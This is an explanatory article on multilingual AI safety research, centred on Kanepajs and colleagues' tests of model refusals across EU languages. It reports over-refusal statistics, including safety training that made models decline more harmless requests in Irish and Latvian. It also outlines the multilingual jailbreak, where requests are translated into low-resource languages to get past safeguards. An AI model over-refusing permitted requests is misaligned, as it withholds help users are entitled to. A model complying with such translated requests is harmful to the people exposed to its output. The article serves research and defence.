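# Artūrs Kanepajs on language equity in AI safety

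## What Kanepajs argues about small languages and AI safety

Artūrs Kanepajs (Kaņepājs in Latvian spelling) is a Latvian researcher in AI governance, the study of how states and companies should control the development and use of artificial intelligence. He argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to be less capable and have weaker safeguards in languages with little digital text. He says this disadvantages speakers of those languages and lets people who want dangerous help use them to bypass a model's safeguards.

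Kanepajs came to the subject from economics and risk analysis. According to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*, he holds an MSc from the Stockholm School of Economics and a postgraduate certificate from Cambridge, and turned to AI governance in mid-2023 after more than a decade in finance. His project at ERA, which runs a research programme in AI safety and governance, was titled "Toward Linguistically Inclusive AI Safety". On the Effective Altruism Forum, he also describes himself as founder and board chair of Effective Altruism Latvia, part of a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

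Kanepajs's views on language appear in two joint papers. The main one, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024), reports tests of five leading models in the 24 official languages of the EU and draws policy proposals from the results. Vladimir Ivanov was another ERA fellow and Richard Moulange worked at the University of Cambridge; they and Kanepajs presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The other paper, *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025), uses a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, to compare models in English, Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language of the Kenyan coast. Kanepajs is the last of its four authors, after Naome Etori, Kevin Lu and Randu Karisa. The benchmark covers ability only, so his argument about safety comes from the 2024 paper. There is no known talk, interview or forum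 post by him on languages, under either spelling of his name.

"Language equity" is a label for Kanepajs's position, not his own term for it. The 2024 paper uses "linguistically inclusive" for models that perform well whatever language the user writes in. The phrase "language equity" appears only once in the 2025 paper, in a survey of earlier work.

### Why a model can be weaker and less guarded in Latvian

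A language can be at a disadvantage at either of two stages in a language model's training. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, most of it English, and the model learns grammar, facts and ways of reasoning from this. They later give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Kanepajs and colleagues use a language's corpus share, meaning its percentage of the public web archive Common Crawl, as a proxy for how much text in that language models are trained on. English has 43.8% and Latvian 0.0882%, so the archive holds about 500 times as much English as Latvian. Following earlier researchers, they sort languages into three bands.

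| Band | Corpus share | Official EU languages | Speakers in the EU (first mother tongue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | over 1% | English | 9.2 million |
| High-resource | over 1% | German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Polish, Czech | 326.9 million |
| Medium-resource | 0.1–1% | Swedish, Hungarian, Greek, Romanian, Danish, Slovak, Finnish, Bulgarian, Croatian, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Estonian | 83.3 million |
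| Low-resource | under 0.1% | Latvian, Irish, Maltese | 2.2 million |

The cut-offs are a convention, and the three low-resource languages differ widely in how much text they have. Latvian has about 13 times as much as Irish and 20 times as much as Maltese, and its share is just below that of Estonian (0.1285%), which is in the middle band. The bands also do not follow the number of speakers, since Latvian has more speakers than Estonian. Kanepajs and colleagues concede that the thresholds need more validation, and that nobody has properly established how closely corpus share matches the mix of languages in developers' training data, which most developers do not disclose.

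A model's performance in Latvian does not fall in proportion to the 500-fold shortage of text, because much of what it learns from English carries over. A model that has learned chemistry from English textbooks can answer a chemistry question in Latvian if it has learned enough Latvian to connect the words. In the benchmark by Etori and colleagues, the best model answered 92.8% of questions correctly in English and 88.8% in Latvian. The quality of a model's Latvian may still suffer in ways that a multiple-choice test cannot measure. In Research Latvia's *World-Class AI Model for European Languages Developed in Latvia*, Artūrs Vasiļevskis, who heads the Latvian language-technology firm Tilde, complains of grammatical mistakes and awkward phrasing when people use popular models in Latvian. Tilde has a rival model to promote, so he is not neutral, but such mistakes are what one would expect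 with so little text. Latvian also has more complex word forms than English, which makes sparse data harder to learn from.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) attributes the language gap to scarce text, unequal resources, and wider social and economic inequality. It says speakers face higher costs and limited access as a result.

Safe behaviour also has to carry over from English to other languages. Developers write most of their safety tests and training examples in English, then rely on the model to recognise the same dangerous requests in other languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and refusals may not transfer as well as knowledge does. A model may know enough Latvian to give detailed instructions but still fail to connect a Latvian request with the English ones it learned to decline. Leading AI developers have little to gain from overstating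 a weakness in their own products, but their association, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade when users write in languages other than English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

### The security argument

A jailbreak is any trick that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A multilingual jailbreak does this by making the request in a language in which the safeguards are weaker. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, 2024) summarises the 2023 work by Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach that drew attention to the problem. They found that unsafe English requests could get past GPT-4's safeguards after translation into low-resource languages.

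Kanepajs and colleagues build on that finding to argue that weak safeguards in one language put people everywhere at risk. The model can follow a request in Latvian well enough to answer it, but its safeguards catch fewer harmful requests in Latvian than in English. Someone who speaks no Latvian can exploit this gap by using a free tool such as Google Translate to turn the request into Latvian and the answer back into English. Because developers offer the same models across the world, both the misuser and the victims may live anywhere.

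A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Call the share of harmful test requests that a model answers its harmful-acceptance rate, and write *a(l)* for that rate in language *l*. An ordinary user meets the rate of the language he or she happens to speak. A misuser who can pick any language meets the highest one:

max over all *l* of *a(l)*

Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests in each of 99 languages and 30% in the hundredth. The average is only about 1.3%, but anyone who finds the hundredth language can get answers to 30% of harmful requests, no matter how many people speak it. This is why the 2024 paper calls for safety testing in all natural languages, but for ability testing only in the EU's 24 official languages.

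A jailbreak does damage only if the answer is good enough to use, and a model with a poor grasp of a language may misread the request or produce muddled instructions. The most dangerous languages are therefore those where the model's safeguards lag behind its ability, which are not necessarily those with the least text. Latvian, which a strong model handles well, is a better candidate than a language the model barely knows. Whether safeguards weaken as text grows scarcer varies by model, and Kanepajs and colleagues found this pattern in two of their five models.

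Fixing one language also has a limited effect, because if a developer repairs Latvian but not Maltese, a misuser can switch to Maltese. Kanepajs and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks remain a problem "as long as they can be executed in any language". They add that people can mix languages, and that with some 7,000 natural languages, the possible mixtures could run into the millions, too many for outside testers to cover. Taken this far, the security argument supports safeguards that work regardless of language more than it supports attention to Latvian.

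### The fairness argument

The fairness argument does apply to each language separately. Someone who writes to a model in Latvian can be worse off than an English speaker in three ways. The answers may be less useful, the model may give harmful answers that it would withhold in English, and it may refuse more harmless requests. The 2024 paper touches on all three without separating them. The distinction matters because the evidence for each differs and fixing one can make another worse.

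Less useful answers are the best documented of the three. Etori and colleagues found that all eight of their models did best in English, worse in Latvian and worst in Giriama. CEPA's *AI Has a Language Problem* explains that some languages need more tokens, the fragments of text that models process, than English for the same content, so their speakers can pay more and wait longer for a reply. The article also gives an example of cultural error: a model may associate the word "dove" with peace in every language, though in Basque it can be an insult.

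Weaker protection affects people who are not trying to misuse anything. A teenager who asks about extreme dieting in Latvian needs a careful answer as much as one who asks in English. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) report that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. They also report a 20-percentage-point drop in how well models follow instructions, so speakers of these languages get answers that are both more dangerous and less relevant. None of the three is an official EU language, and the figures may not hold for Latvian. "Small" is also a loose term here, because Hausa and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers but little digital text.

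The complaint about refusals has the least support. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, as when a model will not explain how to kill a process on a computer. If models did this more often in Latvian, its speakers would lose useful help without being any safer. Kanepajs and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no evidence of it in any of the five models. It remains a concern mainly because a developer who tightens safeguards clumsily in one language may cause it as a side effect.

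The number of people affected in the EU depends on the standard used. The three low-resource official languages are the first mother tongue of 2.2 million people, about half a percent of the speakers in the table. But English is the first mother tongue of 9.2 million, under 3% of the EU's population, so if the standard is parity with English, the other 412 million have at least a potential complaint. Kanepajs and colleagues rely on the English figure when they describe who stands to benefit. They also cite an estimate that low-resource languages make up over 90% of the world's languages and have 1.2 billion speakers. Their legal argument does not depend on these numbers, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination by language however few speakers a language has.

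### Where the two arguments pull apart

Lowering the rate at which models accept harmful requests in Latvian to the English level improves both fairness and security. It protects Latvian speakers and removes an opening for people who want to misuse the models.

They diverge on how capable models should be in small languages. Better Latvian makes a model more useful to the 1.3 million people in the EU who speak it as their first mother tongue, and makes its answers more usable for anyone who reaches the model through a translation tool. But Kanepajs and colleagues say that models' strong, if uneven, command of many languages is what makes the attack possible. Someone who cared only about security could conclude that developers should leave small languages poorly served, or block them. As of 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no case in which a developer had blocked a language entirely.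 Milder measures can also make models less useful. For instance, instructing a model to "think in English" may make it safer but less effective in the user's own language.

Someone who cared only about usefulness would make the opposite mistake and improve a model's Latvian without checking whether it also refuses dangerous requests in that language. The definition of a linguistically inclusive model covers performance but not safety, so a model could meet it and still give dangerous instructions in Maltese. Safety is a separate requirement, expressed by the word "safe" in the paper's title.

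A diagram near the start of the paper shows the authors' answer. Neglecting jailbreaks raises the risk of misuse, neglecting ability keeps the benefits of AI from spreading, and only attention to both leads to what they call safe multilingual frontier AI ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). The practical reason to combine them is that either measure is easy to satisfy alone. A model that refused every request in Latvian would have a perfect harmful-acceptance rate of zero, while a model with fluent Latvian and no safeguards could top every test of ability.

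Keeping models bad at Latvian would do little to protect the world. A model that already scores within four points of its English result is capable enough to be misused in Latvian, and because so much of that ability carries over from English, it will probably grow whether or not developers try to improve it. Holding Latvian back would also deprive its speakers of useful help. Developers can still decide whether safeguards keep pace with the model's ability in Latvian.

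## Measuring whether a model is as safe and as able in a small language

To tell whether safeguards keep pace with ability in a small language, researchers have to measure both. Kanepajs has co-written a test of safety (the 2024 paper) and a test of ability (LAG-MMLU). Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the scores are out of date, but the methods and their weaknesses still apply to any model.

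### How the 2024 safety test worked

Kanepajs and colleagues hypothesized that in languages with a smaller corpus share, models would accept harmful requests more often and also refuse harmless ones more often.

They used the EU AI Act's computing threshold for "systemic risk" as a guide to which models could harm a whole society, and chose GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. They added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its high scores and Mistral Large 2 as the largest model from the EU. OpenAI and Google listed every official EU language except Irish and Maltese as supported, while Mistral listed seven, Meta six and Anthropic three.

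The requests came from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), an English benchmark for over-refusal. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and hate. Mixtral then rewrote each one into five versions meant to sound dangerous without being so, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, and about 80,000 passed. From these, Cui and colleagues picked about 1,000 "hard" requests that at least three leading models had refused. They also released about 600 harmful requests. Kanepajs and colleagues shuffled the hard and harmful sets and took the first 100 requests from each.

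Because of this selection, models refuse far more often in the test than they would in daily use, but the refusal rates are still useful for comparing languages.

The requests were then translated into the other 23 languages with Google Translate, which covers every official EU language and which someone trying to misuse a model might realistically use. The translations are less representative of what native speakers would ask, since they would phrase things differently and might ask about harms that no English author thought of. Kanepajs and colleagues list this as one of the limitations of their work.

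GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, sorted the answers into three groups. "Accepted" meant the answer stayed on topic and did what the user asked. "Rejected" covered plain refusals and answers that acknowledged the harm and either tried to dissuade the user or offered alternatives. "Unclear" covered nonsense, misreadings and answers with nothing usable. Five models each answered 200 requests in each of 24 languages. Collecting the 24,000 answers cost $134.54, little enough that any developer could run such a test on every new model.

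The last step was to check whether the rates depended on corpus share. Kanepajs and colleagues used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes:

P(accepted) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

Here X is the logarithm of a language's corpus share, β₀ sets the general level and β₁ is the slope. A negative slope means the model accepts more harmful requests as the share falls. For each model, they fitted a second curve to its refusals of harmless requests. Because one or two of the ten slopes could look significant by chance, they adjusted the p-values.

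### What the five models did

GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted more harmful requests in languages with less text, with adjusted p-values below 0.001. Kanepajs and colleagues detected no trend in either direction for the other three models.

The curve for GPT-4o has an intercept of −2.71 and a slope of −0.15. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but its p-values fit only the natural log of the percentage share. Latvian's share is 0.0882%, and the natural log of 0.0882 is −2.43. Multiplying by −0.15 gives 0.36, and adding the intercept gives −2.35, which the formula converts to a harmful-acceptance rate of 8.7%. The same steps give 3.6% for English and 13% for Maltese. The table shows the results for all five models. Its last column uses a straight-line fit to give the refusal rate for harmless requests in a language with a 1% share, about the same share as Czech.

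| Model | Slope for harmful requests | English | Latvian | Maltese | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | 3.7% | 11.2% | 18.3% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | 3.6% | 8.7% | 13.1% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 (not significant) | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 55% |

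These figures come from fitted curves, not direct counts. The test used only 100 harmful requests per language, so a count for Latvian alone would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. This makes the test better at showing a trend across languages than at ranking any two of them.

None of the five models refused harmless requests detectably more often in smaller languages, so the second hypothesis failed for all of them. But Claude and Gemini, which accepted the fewest harmful requests, also refused the most harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found the same trade-off in English across 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Claude and Gemini's low and fairly even rates of accepting harmful requests may therefore partly reflect general caution, and not only safeguards that transfer well between languages.

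### How such a test can mislead

Translation can change what a request means. GPT-4o accepted 19 of an initial set of 256 harmful requests in Latvian. A native speaker checked those 19 and found that 2 had become harmless in translation. In one, a phrase about exploiting people had become one about drawing on their strengths, and GPT-4o replied with advice on hiring a diverse workforce. Leaving out both lowers the acceptance rate in that set from 7.4% to 6.6%, still well above the fitted English rate. Nobody made the same check for Irish or Maltese, where Google Translate may do worse. Kanepajs and colleagues concede that translation errors could overturn a result that was only just significant.

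The sorting is a bigger worry because no human checked it. Kanepajs and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's sorting with the larger GPT-4o's on a sample of answers and found no significant differences, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. If GPT-4o mini reads Maltese less well than German, its errors will vary with corpus share and could create or hide a slope. The "unclear" group can also make a weak model look safer than it is. If a model replies with nonsense because its Maltese is poor, the regression counts the harmful request as not accepted.

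Comparison with the original English results suggests that how answers are sorted makes a large difference. Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the sorter, report that GPT-4o accepted 15.1% of the harmful requests and refused 6.7% of the hard harmless ones. The 2024 curves imply about 3.6% and 40% for English. Randomly drawing 100 requests would hardly ever change a refusal rate from 7% to 40%, so unless English lies far from the fitted curve, the two teams' sorters probably counted different answers as refusals. An answer that begins with a warning and then helps could be counted either way. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly agree (88% and 89% of harmless requests refused), perhaps because flat refusals leave less to interpret. Rates from different studies are therefore a poor guide to whether models have improved, unless the studies sorted answers by the same rule.

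The 2,400 answers behind each slope also provide less evidence than they seem to. The regression treats every answer as independent, but the same 100 requests recur in every language. Reusing the requests does mean that differences between Latvian and English can't come from one language getting tougher requests. But if a few requests get through in many small languages, the regression counts each repeat as new evidence. Answers in one language are also affected by the same quirks, such as the quality of Google's Maltese translations. As a more cautious check, Kanepajs and colleagues treated each language as a single data point and fitted a straight line to the 24 acceptance rates. The slopes for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 were still significant, with weaker p-values of 0.011 and 0.001.

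Only three of the 24 languages are low-resource, and the fit depends heavily on the languages with extreme corpus shares. English, Irish and Maltese account for about two-thirds of the variation in log corpus share, measured as squared distance from the mean. English may be a special case because developers write most of their safety training in it. Part of the slope could reflect a difference between English and the other languages rather than a steady decline from German through Estonian to Maltese. Kanepajs and colleagues suggest comparing English directly with other languages in future work.

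The three models without a detectable slope may still have one. Claude accepted only about 24 of 2,400 harmful requests, which leaves very few acceptances to fit a curve to. Its estimated slope of −0.10 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so the data are compatible with no slope or with one as steep as GPT-4o's. Testing such a cautious model requires many more requests, or harder ones.

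Finally, the harmful requests vary in kind, and few resemble the catastrophic misuse that the security argument is about. In the English results of Cui and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 46.8% of the harmful requests about sex and none of those about self-harm. A single acceptance rate hides such differences and does not measure whether the answers to accepted requests would help anyone do harm.

### Testing ability in Latvian and Giriama

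LAG-MMLU takes its questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Etori and colleagues produced two versions, the longer of which has 500 questions in 55 subjects. Software translated these into Latvian and a person edited the result. A native speaker translated them into Giriama from scratch, because translation systems repeatedly misidentified Giriama as Swahili. The scores below are zero-shot, meaning the models saw no worked examples first. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

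| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 70.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.0% | 70.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 75.6% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 57.3% | 41.0% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 49.3% | 35.6% |

English scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for use in Latvian. The eight models score within 13 points of each other in English, but their Latvian scores span almost 40 points. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 are level in English, but Llama is 13 points behind in Latvian.

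The size of the gap also depends on whether the models reason before answering. When four of the models reasoned step by step, their Latvian scores rose by about 4 to 10 points, while English scores in a similar comparison changed by less than two. The models evidently had some knowledge that they did not use when they answered immediately in Latvian.

Part of the remaining gap comes from bad translation. Mistakes remained after editing in about 6% of the questions. For instance, the answer "Not wrong, wrong" became "Not wrong, Not wrong" in Latvian. By the benchmark paper's estimate, these mistakes widened the gap by about two points, which matters when o1's whole gap is only four. Other questions are about American law or nursery rhymes, so a wrong answer may have little to do with language. Models may also have seen the English questions during training, which would make the gap look larger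 than it is.

The shorter version, which Etori and colleagues presented at a Nordic and Baltic conference, has 112 questions and was given to six models. It was partly meant to test whether human editing is worth the cost. The models averaged 71.3% on raw machine-translated Latvian and 74.3% after editing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Etori and colleagues conclude that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language like Latvian. That is reasonable for ranking models, since their order was the same either way, but less safe for measuring how far Latvian scores fall below English ones. Five of the six models improved with editing, and three points is about a third of the average gap between English and edited Latvian.

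### Other Latvian tests

In *First Steps in Benchmarking Latvian in Large Language Models*, Skadiņa, Bakanovs and Darģis (2025) found larger effects from editing, though only in one subject. Correcting the machine translation of MMLU's sociology questions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 3 points and Gemini 1.0 Pro's by 9.

They also used Belebele, a set of 900 reading questions that Meta had people translate without the help of software. GPT-4o scored 94% in Latvian and 95% in English. The gap is probably smaller than on exam questions because Belebele prints the passage that contains the answer, so the model has to understand Latvian but need not recall facts. Mistral Large still dropped from 96% in English to 85% in Latvian, and small models fell much further. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on an ordinary computer, dropped from 87% to 63%. People who use a small model to save money or protect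 their privacy therefore face a wider gap than users of the best commercial models. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) reports similar weakness on a Latvian version of MMLU, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.6% and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 60.7%.

None of these tests requires a model to write Latvian. *Localizing AI* (Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2025) tested how well open models write freely in Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian. Some translated almost as well as the best systems, but every model got at least one word in 20 wrong in its own text. The researchers work for Tilde, which sells a competing product, but the result fits the complaints about clumsy Latvian and shows how much a multiple-choice score can miss.

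Work from 2026 adds Latvian scores mainly for specialised or smaller models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that Tilde's own model beat other open models in 20 of 23 languages on MultiBLiMP, a test of grammar. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) covers models that classify text rather than chat. The best one, trained on Latvian alone, scored 50.9 on a test of everyday cause and effect, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Most multilingual models and older Latvian ones scored below 20. These results are good evidence that training on Latvian text helps, but they don't measure how well the leading chatbots of 2026 handle the language.

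Estonian researchers have done more to check their tools. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as an automatic grader, agrees closely with human graders. They judged the quality of answers, not refusals, but the 2024 safety test needs the same kind of check. The Institute of the Estonian Language's public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, ranks models on six Estonian benchmarks covering safety, language and knowledge. Coverage is thinner for the smallest EU languages. OpenGPTX's *European LLM Leaderboard* has ability scores in 21 languages, but not in Irish or Maltese, where the 2024 curves predict the highest acceptance rates for GPT-4o and Mistral.

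### Whether weak Latvian and weak safeguards go together

The July 2024 release of Mistral Large had the steepest slope for harmful requests in the safety test and the lowest Latvian score, 57.1%, in the shorter version of LAG-MMLU. Both results may come from too little training in small languages.

One model cannot establish that, and Llama 3.1 405B, also the same release in both studies, is evidence against it. Its Latvian score was the second lowest at 68.8%, 15 points below its English score, yet it showed no sign of accepting more harmful requests in smaller languages. GPT-4o clearly did accept more of them in smaller languages, although its Latvian was much better than Llama's, but this comparison is weaker because the two studies used different releases of GPT-4o. The safety results also cover 24 languages, while the ability scores cover only Latvian and Giriama. To find out whether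 the two weaknesses go together, researchers would have to test many models for both safety and ability in the same languages. Until they do, a model's Latvian exam score is not evidence of whether it will refuse dangerous requests in Latvian.

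## Closing the safety gap without making models less useful

If a model that learns to decline dangerous requests in English also declines them in every other language it understands, developers don't need to do extra work to protect Latvian speakers. Otherwise, they need extra data, filters or instructions, each of which can make the model less useful.

### How a refusal learned in English could work in Latvian

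A language model converts a request into long lists of numbers, called an internal representation, before it answers. Requests with the same meaning in two languages tend to get similar representations, so refusal could carry over from English to Latvian as knowledge does.

Researchers can look for this inside a model. They average its representations of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

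refusal direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding this refusal direction to the model's representation of a new request pushes the model towards refusing it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) tested whether a direction calculated in one language also controls refusals in others. It did, almost perfectly, among languages in which the model already refused reliably. But the 14 languages tested included only one with very little data, Yoruba, and the effect was weaker there.

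*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the test on one open model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction nearly eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian but only about halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. A model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to trigger its refusal, but this model's representations separated the two clearly in English, less clearly in Belarusian and poorly in Bashkir and Tajik.

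Transfer could also fail in a language the model understands well, if the model has learned to react to certain English phrases rather than the intention behind them. Fixing this requires safety examples in more languages, whereas weak comprehension calls for more text in the language concerned.

### What the training experiments found

In an early experiment, described in *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated safety examples into several languages and trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on all of them together. Before training, the model gave harmful answers at about the same rate in five high-resource languages (77.4%) and five low-resource ones, including Hausa and Urdu (80.4%). After training on example answers, the rates were 57.4% and 70.6%. With reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers, they were 66.0% and 78.0%. The low-resource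 languages improved little even though the training included examples in them, so the problem was not only that safety training failed to transfer between languages. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the scarcity of text in these languages in the first stage of training.

Newer work reports better results for Latvian. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took two sizes of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled and trained them to refuse again. They showed the models pairs of answers to harmful requests, one a refusal and one harmful, and adjusted them to prefer the refusal. They varied the languages of the examples, then tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table gives the harmful-acceptance rates in Latvian.

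| Languages of the examples | Number of examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| English only | 2,889 | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Eleven languages, without English | 31,779 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| All twelve, including Latvian | 34,668 | 8.9% | 1.1% |

English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in Latvian. In the larger model, examples in Latvian and other smaller languages removed most of the rest. The full set is 12 times as large as the English one, but size is probably not the main reason, because six times as many examples in high-resource languages barely changed the Latvian rate. English-only training left the larger model with harmful answer rates of 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian.

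The smaller model did slightly better in Latvian when trained only on English examples than when trained on the full set. It even did better than when trained only on Latvian examples, which left it accepting 8.1% of harmful requests in Latvian and 35% in English. But English-only training reduced the share of answers in the user's own language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The results may also overstate how well English-only training works, since the models had already been through Meta's safety training and may have kept traces of it.

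Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, looked at whether safety training in many languages protects speakers of languages left out of it. They trained small open models on examples in 44 languages and tested them in 60. Llama 3.1 8B's average harmful-acceptance rate fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the training languages other than English, and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the 16 new languages.

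Those 16 include Irish and Maltese, and Latvian was among the training languages, so the study covers all three of the EU's low-resource official languages. It also measures over-refusal, using harmless requests worded almost the same as the harmful ones.

| Model | Language | Harmful requests accepted, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Latvian | 9.5% → 1.1% | 7.5% → 6.8% |
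| Apertus 8B | Irish | 10.6% → 1.8% | 3.5% → 12.0% |
| Apertus 8B | Maltese | 10.1% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latvian | 18.9% → 3.2% | 1.4% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Irish | 4.6% → 0.6% | 0.0% → 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maltese | 8.4% → 1.5% | 3.0% → 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Latvian | 21.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 19.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Irish | 10.8% → 1.5% | 4.4% → 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Maltese | 10.4% → 6.0% | 0.6% → 1.6% |

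Harmful answers became rarer in every row, but over-refusal rose sharply in Irish for all three models and in Latvian for Olmo. In English it fell or stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only English would have missed these increases. Kanepajs and colleagues found no such problem in smaller languages in 2024, but these results show that reducing harmful answers can cause it.

The over-refusal figures are probably too high. Fluent speakers with safety experience checked the labels for Neuwinger and colleagues and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The training also made the models worse at other tasks. Llama's score on a school mathematics test dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%.

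Some low starting rates of harmful acceptance may also reflect nonsense answers rather than good safeguards. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes this in African languages, where training replaced accidental non-answers with proper refusals. But in Amharic, the training by Neuwinger and colleagues raised Olmo's harmful-acceptance rate from 5.8% to 23.1%.

The experiments suggest that transfer works for a language like Latvian, which current models handle fairly well, though examples in the language itself can still help. Transfer is less dependable for languages with much less text. Shen and colleagues may have got worse results partly because they used an older model and languages it handled poorly.

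### The remedies and what they cost

Kanepajs and his co-authors ran no training experiments, but they reviewed four remedies that other researchers had proposed.

The simplest approach is to tell the model to "think in English" before it answers, which brings the request closer to the examples in its safety training. Kanepajs and colleagues warn that this can make the model less useful, but the loss seems to vary with the model. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tried a related method, using software to translate ordinary tasks into English and the answers back. This improved the 8B models' fluency and correctness in smaller languages, but the 70B models gained little. Working through English may therefore not make a weak model less useful, but there is less reason to do this with a strong one. Translation also takes time and can remove the context that makes a phrase an insult or a threat,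 as Lucas and colleagues point out.

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Kanepajs and colleagues cite Meta's tests, in which its filter, Llama Guard, reduced harmful answers from Llama 3.1 405B with little or no increase in over-refusal. Meta ran those tests in eight languages, which did not include Latvian. Kanepajs and colleagues describe all eight as high-resource, whereas *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) puts six in that category.

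Good results in widely spoken languages are weak evidence that a filter will work in a language with few speakers. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 models as filters on 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% for standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. If filters struggle with dialects of English, a developer needs to test them in Latvian before relying on them there.

The third remedy is to have a model write its own safety examples in many languages. This is cheap, but Kanepajs and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models refuse more harmless requests. A well-behaved model will also often refuse to translate the dangerous requests needed for the data. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the dangerous words with blanks, translating the harmless template that remained, and then filling in the blanks. Filling the same blanks with harmless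 words gave them examples to teach the model when not to refuse.

Even with those examples, the first round of training raised Olmo's average over-refusal outside English from 2.7% to 28.4%. A second round, based on preferences between pairs of the model's own answers, lowered it to 19.8%. For Apertus, the first round raised the rate from 10.3% to 13.4%, and the second lowered it to 6.3%. So this method does not have to increase over-refusal, but it can work for one model and not for another. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) takes another approach, training only the parts of a model that handle safety in several languages at once, and finds no excessive refusal afterwards.

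The last remedy is to have people write the examples, and Kanepajs and colleagues favour it for keeping both safety and ability. They report that in 2024 work by Aakanksha and colleagues, just 900 prompts, half of which required local knowledge, cut the success of jailbreaks by more than half. The results they describe are encouraging, but they come from one small model, Aya 23 8B, and six high-resource languages, so they don't show that 900 prompts would be enough for Latvian or Maltese.

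Local knowledge seems to matter. Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated requests with versions that named local groups, events and institutions. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, the local versions got past the models' safeguards about as often, but fewer than half of the weaknesses appeared with both versions. A developer who only translates English examples will miss some of the requests that a Latvian speaker might make.

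This mainly takes money and time. Kanepajs and colleagues estimate that writing such prompts for all 24 official EU languages would take a small fraction of a leading model's budget, which exceeded $100 million in 2024. Finding enough native speakers willing to write harmful requests may be harder than paying them.

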